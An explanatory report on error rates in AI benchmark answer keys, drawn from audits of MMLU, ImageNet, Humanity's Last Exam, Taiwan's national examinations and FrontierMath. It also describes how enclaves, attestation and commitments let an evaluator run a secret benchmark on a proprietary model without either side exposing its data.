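# Errors in AI benchmark answer keys and how to check a key that must stay secret

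## Why some answer keys are kept secret, and what that prevents

Developers, researchers and governments compare AI models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with reference answers. A grader compares each output with the reference answer, and the model's score is the share it got right. This assumes that the reference answers are correct, and sometimes they aren't. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, includes a question about what happens to US net exports and US gross domestic product (GDP) when an American imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The reference answer is that both fall. Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, put MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys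 Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 answered that net exports fall and GDP stays flat, which is wrong under MMLU's reference answer.

In fact the models were right. Net exports are the value of a country's exports minus the value of its imports, and they enter GDP, as Song explains in *How to Think About Net Exports* (2026), so that GDP measures what a country produces rather than what it spends. Suppose the system costs $500. Consumer spending goes up by $500, net exports go down by $500, and the two changes cancel. An economics textbook from Saylor Academy makes the same point in general form: the formula subtracts imports only because the spending figures already include them. (An American shop's markup would raise GDP a little, which puts the reference answer further off.)

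### Items, keys and errors

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, together with its reference answer. The answer key is the set of reference answers or, for programming tasks, the test programs that a model's code has to pass. A key error is an item whose reference answer is wrong, incomplete or not the only defensible one, and the error rate, ε, is the share of items with a key error. Some key errors are clerical. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an earlier audit of MMLU, describes items where the original source gives B as the answer and MMLU lists C. The net-exports item could be a clerical error or a misunderstanding of the economics, and we can't tell which from the key alone.

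The term "flawed item" covers key errors as well as questions that are ambiguous or impossible to answer. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* also includes grading faults, such as a grader that rejects "4.00" because the key reads "4". The model then loses the mark even though the reference answer is correct.

Yue and Vance could catch the net-exports error because anyone can download MMLU's questions, read its key and dispute the answers. A secret key is one that neither the tested party nor the public can read. Secrecy therefore makes errors harder for outsiders to catch, but evaluators accept this drawback for reasons unrelated to hiding mistakes.

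### What the evaluator hides, and what the model owner hides

Some answer keys are kept secret mainly to prevent contamination, which occurs when a model sees test questions or answers during training. A contaminated model can score well by recall, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new question. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) also counts partial copies and altered versions as contamination. For example, a model trained on an English benchmark may reuse its answers on a translation it has never seen.

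Benchmark data can leak into training data without anyone cheating. Web crawlers collect benchmark files, and researchers leak questions by putting them to a model. Balloccu and colleagues, whose survey Rajore and colleagues cite, estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through services whose terms did not rule out training on user input. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested.

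Public benchmarks quickly lose their usefulness as a result. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that builds benchmarks, reports that the BenchRisk framework scored 26 benchmarks for longevity, with a median of 5 out of 100. AILuminate, MLCommons' own test of how models respond to hazardous requests, scored 75. MLCommons runs AILuminate privately and keeps prompts in reserve to replace those in use. MLCommons is promoting its own product, but it describes BenchRisk as independent, and a median of 5 is low.

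Evaluators also worry about leaks when the subject is dangerous. A test of a model's skill at cyberattacks may itself contain harmful information, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, so a leak could do damage well beyond spoiling the benchmark.

The model's owner also has secrets, above all the weights, the numbers that training produces and that define the model. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying that cost. A thief could also remove the safeguards, so governments have begun to treat protecting weights as a matter of national security.

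An evaluator can keep its questions secret when testing an open-weight model by downloading the model and running the test on machines it controls. With a proprietary model, the evaluator usually has to send its questions through the developer's API, the interface outsiders use to query the model, and the developer's servers receive them in plain text. Contracts and promises not to log the questions reduce the risk, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to keep them. The developer could hand over the weights instead, but it would then bear the risk, and developers rarely agree. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

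Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P_M is the information that the model owner wants to keep private, and R_M is the information it may demand from the evaluator. P_E and R_E are the evaluator's equivalents. The problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty, meaning each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The answer key belongs in P_E. It also belongs in R_M when the owner doubts a mark, because the owner can't dispute a reference answer without reading it.

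### Ways to run a private test

TRUCE, which Rajore and colleagues built at Microsoft Research India, was an early attempt to get around the deadlock. It supports five arrangements, which differ in who can see what and whom the parties must trust.

| Arrangement | Who could see the questions | Who could see the weights | What the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator queries the owner's API | Evaluator and model owner | Model owner | The owner won't train on the questions |
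| Evaluator runs an open-weight model | Evaluator | Everyone | The evaluator runs the test correctly |
| A third party runs the test | Evaluator and third party | Model owner and third party | The third party |
| The test runs in an enclave | Evaluator | Model owner | The hardware and the agreed software |
| Secure multi-party computation | Evaluator | Model owner | The cryptography and, in the fastest versions, that both sides follow the protocol |

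Secure multi-party computation lets two computers compute a joint result by exchanging encrypted messages, so that neither learns the other's input. It needs the least trust but the most time and data transfer. Rajore and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on a language benchmark of 5,153 samples. Each sample took 0.053 seconds on a trusted third party's machine, 0.054 seconds in an enclave and 12.3 seconds under secure multi-party computation. For the whole test, secure multi-party computation moved about 199,000 gigabytes of data between the machines, compared with 26 for the other two methods. It also required both sides to know the model's architecture. Later pilots have used enclaves, presumably because they are much faster and transfer far less data.

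### How an enclave works

An enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything in its memory with a separate key, which it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. An operator who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

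Encryption keeps the operator out, but it doesn't show the two parties what the software inside the enclave will do with their files. A malicious program could copy out the questions unobserved. Trask and colleagues describe how the parties rule this out, beginning with measurement. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The resulting chain of hashes covers everything from the firmware to the program that runs the test.

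In the next step, attestation, the hardware signs a report that lists the hashes, and each party checks the report separately. The party verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and confirms that the report is fresh by checking that it includes a random number the party has just chosen. It then compares the hashes with the ones it expects. For this comparison to mean much, outsiders must be able to build the same software from public source code and get identical hashes. Otherwise a party learns only that some fixed program is running, not which one. One outsider who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

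The two sides upload their secrets only after that. One uploads the model's weights and code, and the other uploads the questions and test code. Nothing runs until both have approved the code. A party whose code contains trade secrets may black out parts of it, provided the enclave confirms that those parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The enclave then runs the test and releases the result to one party or both, as they agreed beforehand. The party that launched the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power over it.

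The scheme still requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the lowest layers of the chip's software are closed. A manufacturer that colluded with the cloud provider could defeat the scheme.

### The first live test between two organisations

The first trial of this design was in 2024, when Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined that handles the uploads and approvals, to run GPT-2, an old model, on five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that both the model and the data were public, so the trial had no secrets to protect.

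The first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect took place in 2026. Google DeepMind announced it in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), and a paper by Trask and colleagues gives the technical details. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. The questions came from AILuminate's reserve set, prompts that no model had ever processed, and covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the test in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 processor in Google's cloud. AVERI could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a parallel test on the same model with its own private prompts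 about harmful content in Singapore.

The paper omits scores and the number of prompts AVERI used, so it is evidence about the method but not about Gemini. The pilot also fell short of the design in three ways. First, Gemini's software included proprietary components that the engineers could not replace in the time they had, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or restrict all of it to the agreed list of functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Second, although the source code of the enclave's operating system is open and Google publishes the expected hashes, outsiders could not rebuild the system and get identical hashes, because each build uses a private signing key as an input. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

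That last shortcoming looks the most serious for tests between rivals. An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user, and here the cloud provider also owned the tested model. Partners in a pilot can accept that, but a government testing a foreign developer's model on the developer's own cloud probably could not.

The grading took place outside the enclave. AILuminate has no list of reference answers. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, specialised AI models normally decide whether each response violates the benchmark's guidelines, but in the pilot AVERI's staff judged the responses themselves. The first live enclave test therefore protected a set of questions, not an answer key. Google DeepMind saw no responses, so it could not contest any particular judgement. An evaluator with a conventional key could load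 it into the enclave with the questions and have the program mark the responses there, but the model's owner would still be unable to contest a mark.

### What a verified run leaves open

Attestation covers what happens inside the enclave, but it does not stop an evaluator from showing auditors a carefully checked key and later loading a worse one. A commitment prevents this. The evaluator combines the secret file with a random number and publishes a hash of the two. The random number keeps outsiders from guessing the contents, which would be easy if the file were a single letter from A to D. Rajore and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked box that the recipient holds but cannot see into, and whose contents the sender cannot change. If the evaluator later loads the file and the random number into an enclave, the enclave can recompute the hash and run only if it matches the published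 one. Under secure multi-party computation, the evaluator would instead need a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the other side that the files match without disclosing anything else about them.

Suppose the evaluator commits to a key for the net-exports item in which GDP falls. The enclave confirms that the key matches the commitment, and both sides check the attestation report and approve the code. A model that correctly answers that GDP stays the same is still marked wrong, in a signed and tamper-proof record. Attestation shows that the agreed program ran on the submitted files, and the commitment shows that the key did not change, but neither is evidence that the answers in the key are right.

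Outsiders with time and expertise can help check a public benchmark's answer key, as Yue and Vance did, but they can't check a secret one. Rajore and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 2024 and suggested ways for an auditor to test a private benchmark's quality, though they conceded that the tests might miss real problems. Anyone who has to rely on a score from a secret key, such as a ministry reading test results for another state's model, therefore needs to know how often secret keys are wrong, how the errors affect a result, and how someone can check a key without disclosing it.

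## Auditing a published answer key, and the error rates found

Outsiders can't audit a secret key, so most of the evidence on key errors comes from benchmarks that publish theirs. Auditors have reported error rates from a fraction of one percent to nearly 30%. The rates differ partly because some benchmark builders took more care than others, and partly because auditors choose items in different ways, count different things as errors and settle disagreements by different rules. These choices can affect the reported rate as much as the quality of the key does. For example, three groups audited Humanity's Last Exam and reported widely different rates.

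### How an audit works

The auditor begins by drawing a random sample of items. Checking only suspicious items finds errors faster, but it doesn't show how common errors are in the whole benchmark. For example, Yue and Vance judged 63 of 69 disputed MMLU answers to be wrong, a 91% error rate that applies only to the disputed answers. If the benchmark has parts of very different sizes, the auditor can sample each part separately and weight the results by size.

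Reviewers who know the subject then answer the sampled questions without seeing the key, a method known as blind re-answering. A reviewer who reads the reference answer first may persuade themselves that it is correct. AI models can be swayed in this way. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found that models checking flawed physics solutions flagged an error 66 percentage points less often when they were told that the solution's wrong answer was correct than when they were told the true answer. Human experts are probably less suggestible, but they are unlikely to be immune. Many audits skip blind re-answering because working out an answer takes much longer than checking one.

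Next the auditor compares the reviewers' answers with the key, a step that is easy to get wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* from Taiwan's national examinations, which often repeat a question with its options in a different order. They also checked an older collection from the same source for repeated questions whose keys conflicted. They found 322 conflicts when they compared the answers by letter, but only one when they compared them by text.

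When a reviewer disagrees with the key, the auditor looks for the question's original source. If the source gives a different answer from the key, someone made a copying mistake, and there may be more like it nearby. Taiwan's Ministry of Examination, for example, prints its official answers in grids. Software that reads a grid one cell off gives every question the answer to the one next to it, and Huang and colleagues caught such a shift only by checking individual questions by hand. The original source would also show which kind of mistake caused the error in the net-exports item.

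In the audit behind *Are We Done with MMLU?*, reviewers searched the web for the exact wording of each question, and when they found its source, they still decided for themselves whether the source was right. Good sources sometimes conflict. One MMLU question is about how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013. Our World in Data, a statistics website, supports MMLU's answer, but a survey by the anti-corruption group Transparency International contradicts it.

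The auditor then classifies each fault. The MMLU reviewers used five categories, which would also fit a large share of the errors in other benchmarks. In the logic example below, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

| Fault | Example from MMLU | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which appears nowhere in it | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | In some chemistry items, part of the question became option A and the real option D vanished | 0.44% |
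| No correct answer | Someone cut a question from five options to four and dropped the right one | 0.62% |
| Several correct answers | A logic item accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same thing | 1.54% |
| Wrong key | A virology item recommends sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks | 1.42% |

The last three rows are key errors and total 3.58% of items. The first two rows cover items with a faulty question or options and add 2.91%, so 6.49% of items are flawed in all. The reviewers checked the categories in order and gave each item one label, so an item with an unclear question and a wrong key counts only as unclear. The true share of key errors may therefore be somewhat higher than 3.58%.

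The last step is to rule on the disputed items. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists judge each item and ran several AI models on it repeatedly. The team's own experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and either ruled on the item or left it undecided. An auditor who must call every item right or wrong will end up guessing on the hardest ones and reporting those guesses as findings.

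### What the MMLU audit found

Fourteen reviewers checked 5,700 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, 100 drawn at random from each of the 57 subjects, and found faults in 338 (5.9%). The paper's headline figure is higher, at 6.49%, because it weights each subject by its size and some large subjects had above-average error rates. Sampling error could move the total by about one percentage point either way. The paper's text also gives a figure of more than 9%, which doesn't match its table.

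Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 sampled questions. The key gave the wrong answer for 33 of those. Many of these questions were easy, such as picking out the description of a pandemic, so the reviewers suspected that someone had garbled the answers when copying them from the original textbook. Logical fallacies had 26 flawed questions in 100, and college chemistry had 25. The reviewers found no faults in nine subjects, including philosophy, medical genetics and college physics.

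Virology has only 166 questions in the full benchmark and accounts for about a tenth of the flawed questions estimated across MMLU from the audit. Professional law has 1,534 questions and accounts for nearly a third. Of the 100 law questions sampled, 18 had a fault, usually because more than one answer was right. MMLU's law questions assume American law without saying so or naming a state, and the right answer often depends on which state's law applies. Professional law accounts for more than three quarters of the MMLU questions estimated to have several correct answers.

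An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to any single subject. A model's virology score depends on a key with errors in about 41% of its items, while its philosophy score probably depends on a very good key. An evaluator who writes a test in a narrow, specialised field should worry about the error rate in that field.

The reviewers also disagreed with each other. Three of them independently checked five of the subjects with many faults, and the paper reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is how often two reviewers agree and c is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On whether an item had a fault at all, kappa was 1.0 for formal logic, 0.95 for college chemistry, 0.71 for logical fallacies, 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality. In virology, two reviewers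 who each flagged 57% of items at random would agree about 51% of the time, so a kappa of 0.67 means they agreed on about 84% of items and disagreed on about one in six. Reviewers nearly always agree about chemistry and logic questions, whose answers can be derived, and agree less often where the answer depends on wording or on what the field currently accepts.

### An earlier generation of benchmarks

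Auditors were finding errors in answer keys before language models became the main systems tested. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. The items were simpler than MMLU's, typically a picture with a label such as "tiger", and there were far more of them, over 50 million in one dataset. Reviewers reading a random sample would have spent most of their time on correct labels, so the team used an algorithm to choose which ones to check.

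They trained a model on each dataset and had it estimate the probability of every possible label for items outside its training data. They used these probabilities to estimate how many labels of each kind were wrong, then flagged the items where the model most strongly preferred another label. Five paid crowd workers reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged items. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted the original label. On average, 51% of the flagged items were errors.

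The average error rate over the ten datasets was at least 3.3%. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. For ImageNet, which for years was the main test of image recognition, it was 5.8%, or 2,916 of 50,000 pictures. These figures are minimums because no person checked the items that the algorithm did not flag. The MMLU rate is an estimate that could be too high or too low.

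The ImageNet error rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. For 1,428 of the 2,916 pictures, most workers chose one other label. For 597 most thought both labels applied, for 293 most thought neither did, and for 598 there was no majority. Counting only the first group would halve the rate, to 2.9%.

ImageNet's official test labels are secret, so Northcutt and colleagues audited the public validation set as a substitute.

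### Humanity's Last Exam, audited several times

Few people can check an answer in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, mostly in mathematics and the sciences. Specialists contributed the questions, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI assembled them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take them more than five minutes. After release, the organisers offered rewards to people who reported errors.

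Contributors also had to show that leading AI models got their question wrong. This is a sensible way to keep a benchmark hard, but it raises the error rate. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and models correctly answer 70% of the other 950. The filter removes 665 of those sound questions. It removes almost none of the 50 bad ones, because the key marks a correct answer to them as wrong. The bad questions are now 50 out of 335, so filtering alone has raised the error rate from 5% to about 15%. Any benchmark that filters for questions models fail will have this problem to some degree, whether its key is public or secret.

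FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed the errors in 2025 while testing its agents on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its team used human experts and its own AI tools to check the answers against published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse found about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, with a margin of error of 3.7 points.

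FutureHouse's examples range from fairly clear errors to arguable ones. One question is about how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an outside expert read the American pharmacy standard as applying that limit only to vials, so that an opened ampule must be used at once. Another question is about what adult snakeflies, an order of predatory insects, have been seen to eat. The reference answer is nectar. FutureHouse could not find a source for it, though one may exist in an obscure journal. The 29% figure is therefore only as reliable as the distinction between answers the literature contradicts and answers for which FutureHouse found no support.

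The benchmark's creators then ran their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, and Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the key on about 18%. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. They argue that this rule is close to the one FutureHouse used, so the difference in rules could account for 7 of the 11 points between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. The other 4 points are only slightly more than FutureHouse's margin of error.

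The number of objections needed to flag an item strongly affects how many sound items an audit wrongly flags. Suppose each of three reviewers independently disputes 5% of the sound items by mistake. If one objection is enough, the audit wrongly flags about 14% of the sound items. If two are needed, it wrongly flags fewer than 1%. But requiring two objections can let real errors through, because on a very specialised question only one reviewer may know enough to see that the answer is wrong. Phan and colleagues describe the reverse, where one reviewer knew of an old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. They add that some contributors based questions on their own laboratory experience, which a literature search can't confirm.

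That defence has some merit, but it creates a problem for a benchmark. If only the contributor can confirm an answer, nobody else can tell whether it's wrong.

Phan and colleagues audited two samples of 200 questions and estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole benchmark. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so this estimate is compatible with the 18% they found in biology, chemistry and health.

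In 2026, Zhai and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 items in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided. The repaired and undecided items make up 73% of the exam, but because of how the team sorted the items, that figure is not the share that are defective.

Each item has a question, a reference answer and a written explanation of the answer. Zhai and colleagues checked all three, so the 1,143 repaired items include some where only the explanation was faulty. Those faults don't affect scores, because graders use only the question and the answer. The standard for a sound item was demanding, since reviewers had to accept both the question and the answer and find no serious risk of ambiguity. The undecided group depends partly on which reviewers were available. The team repaired items only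 in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, and computer science, and it put doubtful questions from other fields, such as the humanities, in the undecided group. A history question in that group may therefore be sound.

The score changes that Zhai and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how many repairs affected the question or the answer. For five of the seven models, the gain on all the text-only questions was about 26% of the gain on those with a changed question or answer. The other items should add nothing to the gain, so the changed items must make up about 26% of the text-only questions. The share of key errors is probably lower, since many of the changes to questions fixed broken notation.

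Some of the repaired keys were plainly wrong. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a small model draft text and a larger one accept or reject each piece. The contributor asked how often the larger model would accept the drafts if the two models were identical. The correct acceptance rate is 1, but the key had "less than 1" because the contributor was thinking of tiny numerical differences between two routines that a graphics chip can use for the same calculation. The key to a physics question gave a negative value for an energy that can only be positive.

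Will Yeadon, a contributor to Humanity's Last Exam, and his fellow physicists closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions for an experiment on checking reasoning. They found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. They also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. One of these, about the fatigue life of a metal part, couldn't be answered without assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The question's writer had assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used it would be marked wrong.

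Each of the main auditors had an interest in the result. The creators would like their benchmark to look sound, FutureHouse's own agents were being scored on it, and Alibaba's models were among those that gained from the repairs. Even so, their estimates are closer than they first appear. The physicists and the creators examined different items and both found error rates of about 15% or 16%. The higher figures come from looser counting rules, counting faults in the question as well, or the biology and chemistry questions, which seem to be worse than average. A reasonable estimate of the key-error rate for the whole benchmark is 15% to 25%, and the lower half of that range looks more likely.

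### When the keys agree 99.9% of the time

Taiwan's national examinations are at the other extreme. The Ministry of Examination publishes the papers and official answers for civil servants, nurses, ship's officers and many other professions, and Huang and colleagues processed 15 years of them. Examiners reuse questions, so the team could check whether the ministry had given the same question different answers. The keys agreed in 99.91% of the 31,312 groups of repeated questions they found.

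Only 27 groups disagreed, and 25 of those were false alarms. In 14, the question referred to a picture missing from the extracted text, so questions about two different heart traces, for instance, looked like one question with two answers. Nine differed only in spaces or punctuation. In one, the examiners had rewritten the options, and in another, the question depended on a patient's case history printed elsewhere on the paper. The other two were real conflicts. In one of them, the 2013 key gave the signal from a magnetic pulse sensor as a sine wave, and the 2014 key gave it as a square wave.

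The 99.91% figure measures how often the ministry gave the same answer to a repeated question, not how often its answers were correct. An examiner who reuses an old question will probably reuse its answer too, so the two answers will agree whether or not they are right. For example, if MMLU contained the net-exports item twice with the same wrong reference answer, the two answers would agree perfectly.

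Agreement between repeated questions would be strong evidence if someone had worked out each answer afresh. If two examiners each got a share ε of the answers wrong, independently, their keys would differ on roughly 2ε of the repeated questions. Two real conflicts in 31,312 groups would put ε at about 0.003%, or one wrong answer in every 31,000 questions. That rate is implausibly low for any examination board, and the ministry officially voided about 0.9% of the questions that Huang and colleagues extracted (5,430 of 629,343). The team left the voided questions out, which must have made the remaining key more accurate, but the agreement figure can't show how accurate it is.

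Consistency checks also miss items with a correct answer but a flawed question. After the first release, Huang and colleagues reread all 148 subjects and withdrew another 2,180 items, most of which depended on a figure missing from the text version. Comparing keys would not have caught the items with missing figures, because the ministry's answers were probably correct for anyone who could see them. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the conflicts they found as a lower bound on the error rate, not an estimate of it.

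An evaluator could calculate an agreement rate for a secret key and publish it without revealing any questions, which makes the rate a convenient proof of quality to offer. Anyone who receives it should ask whether different people worked out the repeated answers separately.

### The audits compared

Two rates in this table can be compared only if the auditors chose items in a similar way and counted the same things as errors.

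| Benchmark | Auditor | Date | How the auditor chose items | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten image, text and audio datasets | Northcutt and colleagues | 2021 | An algorithm flagged suspects, and crowd workers checked them | Fewer than three of five workers accepted the label | At least 3.3% on average (5.8% for ImageNet) |
| MMLU | *Are We Done with MMLU?* | 2024 | 100 random questions from each of 57 subjects | Any fault in the question, options or key | 6.5% (key errors alone, 3.6%) |
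| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse, as reported by The Decoder | 2025 | Text-only questions in those subjects | An answer in conflict with published research | 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology, chemistry and health | Phan and colleagues | 2025 | Questions in those subjects | Expert disagreement with the key | 18% (25% if one dissenter is enough) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | Phan and colleagues | 2025 | Two samples of 200 questions | Expert disagreement with the key | 15.4% |
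| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | Zhai and colleagues | 2026 | All 2,500 items | Any fault in the question, answer or explanation | 46% repaired, 28% undecided |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | Yeadon and colleagues | 2026 | 99 text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning | An incorrect or physically impossible answer | 16% |
| Taiwan's national examinations | Huang and colleagues | 2026 | 31,312 groups of repeated questions | Two different official answers to one question | 0.09% (0.006% after a manual check) |

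## Estimating the error rate of a secret key

Someone who relies on a secret key has to estimate its error rate from what its builders disclose and from audits of similar benchmarks. More evaluators are using secret keys. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks AI models, now bases 60% of its main index on tests with private questions or held-out answers. In the same update, it revised "ambiguous or erroneous" questions in one of its own tests.

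The best evidence on how accurate such estimates are comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps almost entirely private. Epoch published estimates of the error rate in 2024 and 2025, then audited the problems in 2026, so we can compare its estimates with the audit results.

### What Epoch believed before the audit

Epoch took more care over FrontierMath than most benchmark builders take. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that more than 60 mathematicians contributed, including professors and Fields medallists. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check, such as a large whole number or a matrix. The chance of guessing an answer correctly was less than 1%. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty.

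Epoch then had experts review a random subsample a second time. About 1 problem in 20 needed correcting, which Besiroglu and colleagues compared to the error rate in ImageNet. They promised more expert review and bigger rewards for reporting errors.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) gives the original estimate as 7%, reports known but uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, and uses 10% as a cautious working figure. Epoch used this figure to estimate how many problems were too hard for AI. Models had between them solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) at least once, and Epoch guessed that more attempts would raise the share to 70% at most. It attributed 10 percentage points of the remaining 30 to errors and 20 to difficulty.

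The 2% figure covered only errors that somebody had noticed, and few people could see the problems. Even the handful of public samples got little scrutiny. In March 2025 *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former mathematics olympiad medallist, pointed out that the first sample contained a formula that made no sense. The mistake took five minutes to spot, but the samples had been online for four months and apparently nobody had reported it. The problem's author confirmed the mistake but added that models had reached roughly correct answers anyway, so they seemed to have worked out the intended formula.

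### The 2026 correction

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but wanted humans to check them all before it published new scores. The corrected version, released on 12 June, changed more problems than the announcement had suggested. The counts below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

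| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share corrected or removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The hardest problems, those in Tier 4, were no more likely to be flawed than the rest, but they were much harder to repair. Epoch gave up on 7 of the 19 flawed problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 flawed problems in the lower tiers.

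The 42% covers flawed items in general, not just wrong answers. Epoch said in 2025 that it was looking for fatal ambiguities in problem statements, mistakes in the answer key, and mistakes in the verification script, the program that compares a model's answer with the reference answer. Its changelog doesn't break down the 147 problems by fault. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI's newsletter, calls the errors "small but critical".

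Some of the flaws were probably not critical for every model. In October 2025, 125 of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 had never been solved. If 43% of the 290 were flawed, that is about 124 problems. If every flaw had made its problem unsolvable, models would already have solved almost every sound problem, which is hard to believe when the best single run scored 29%. Models must have matched the key on a fair number of flawed problems, either by guessing what the author meant or by making the same mistake as the author.

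All models scored higher on the corrected version, but their rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, came top with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The errors in the old version therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but they made every model look worse at mathematics than it was.

### Who could read the problems

FrontierMath was never fully secret from OpenAI, which paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can read the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch held back. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which many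 of the contributing mathematicians didn't know about.

By the definition used here, FrontierMath's key was secret when Epoch tested a model from Anthropic or Google. When Epoch tested an OpenAI model, only the answers to the 50 held-back problems were secret. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained on the other answers, though its access to them isn't evidence that it did. The terms also limited mathematicians with no connection to Epoch or OpenAI, the people most likely to find mistakes, to reading a few samples.

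### Why the second review found so few errors

If 42% of the problems were flawed, luck doesn't explain the figure of 1 in 20, and the second reviewers must have missed most of the flaws in the problems they checked. Even if they had checked only 20 problems and caught every flaw in them, the chance of finding no more than one flawed problem would have been about 1 in 3,500.

A review that catches a share *s* of the flaws will report about *s* times the true rate. Here the review reported 5% and the later audit found 42%, so *s* was about 12%, or one flaw in eight. This figure is rough because the 5% came from an early version, and the problems Epoch added afterwards may have been worse. But *s* would have to be several times larger for the second review to look like a good guide to the true rate.

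The likely reason is that experts need hours or days to solve one of these problems, so the reviewers probably read the problem writers' solutions instead of answering the questions blind. By 2026 AI models could solve many of the problems, which made it easy to attempt all of them afresh. That is probably how an AI-assisted review found errors that two rounds of review by mathematicians had missed.

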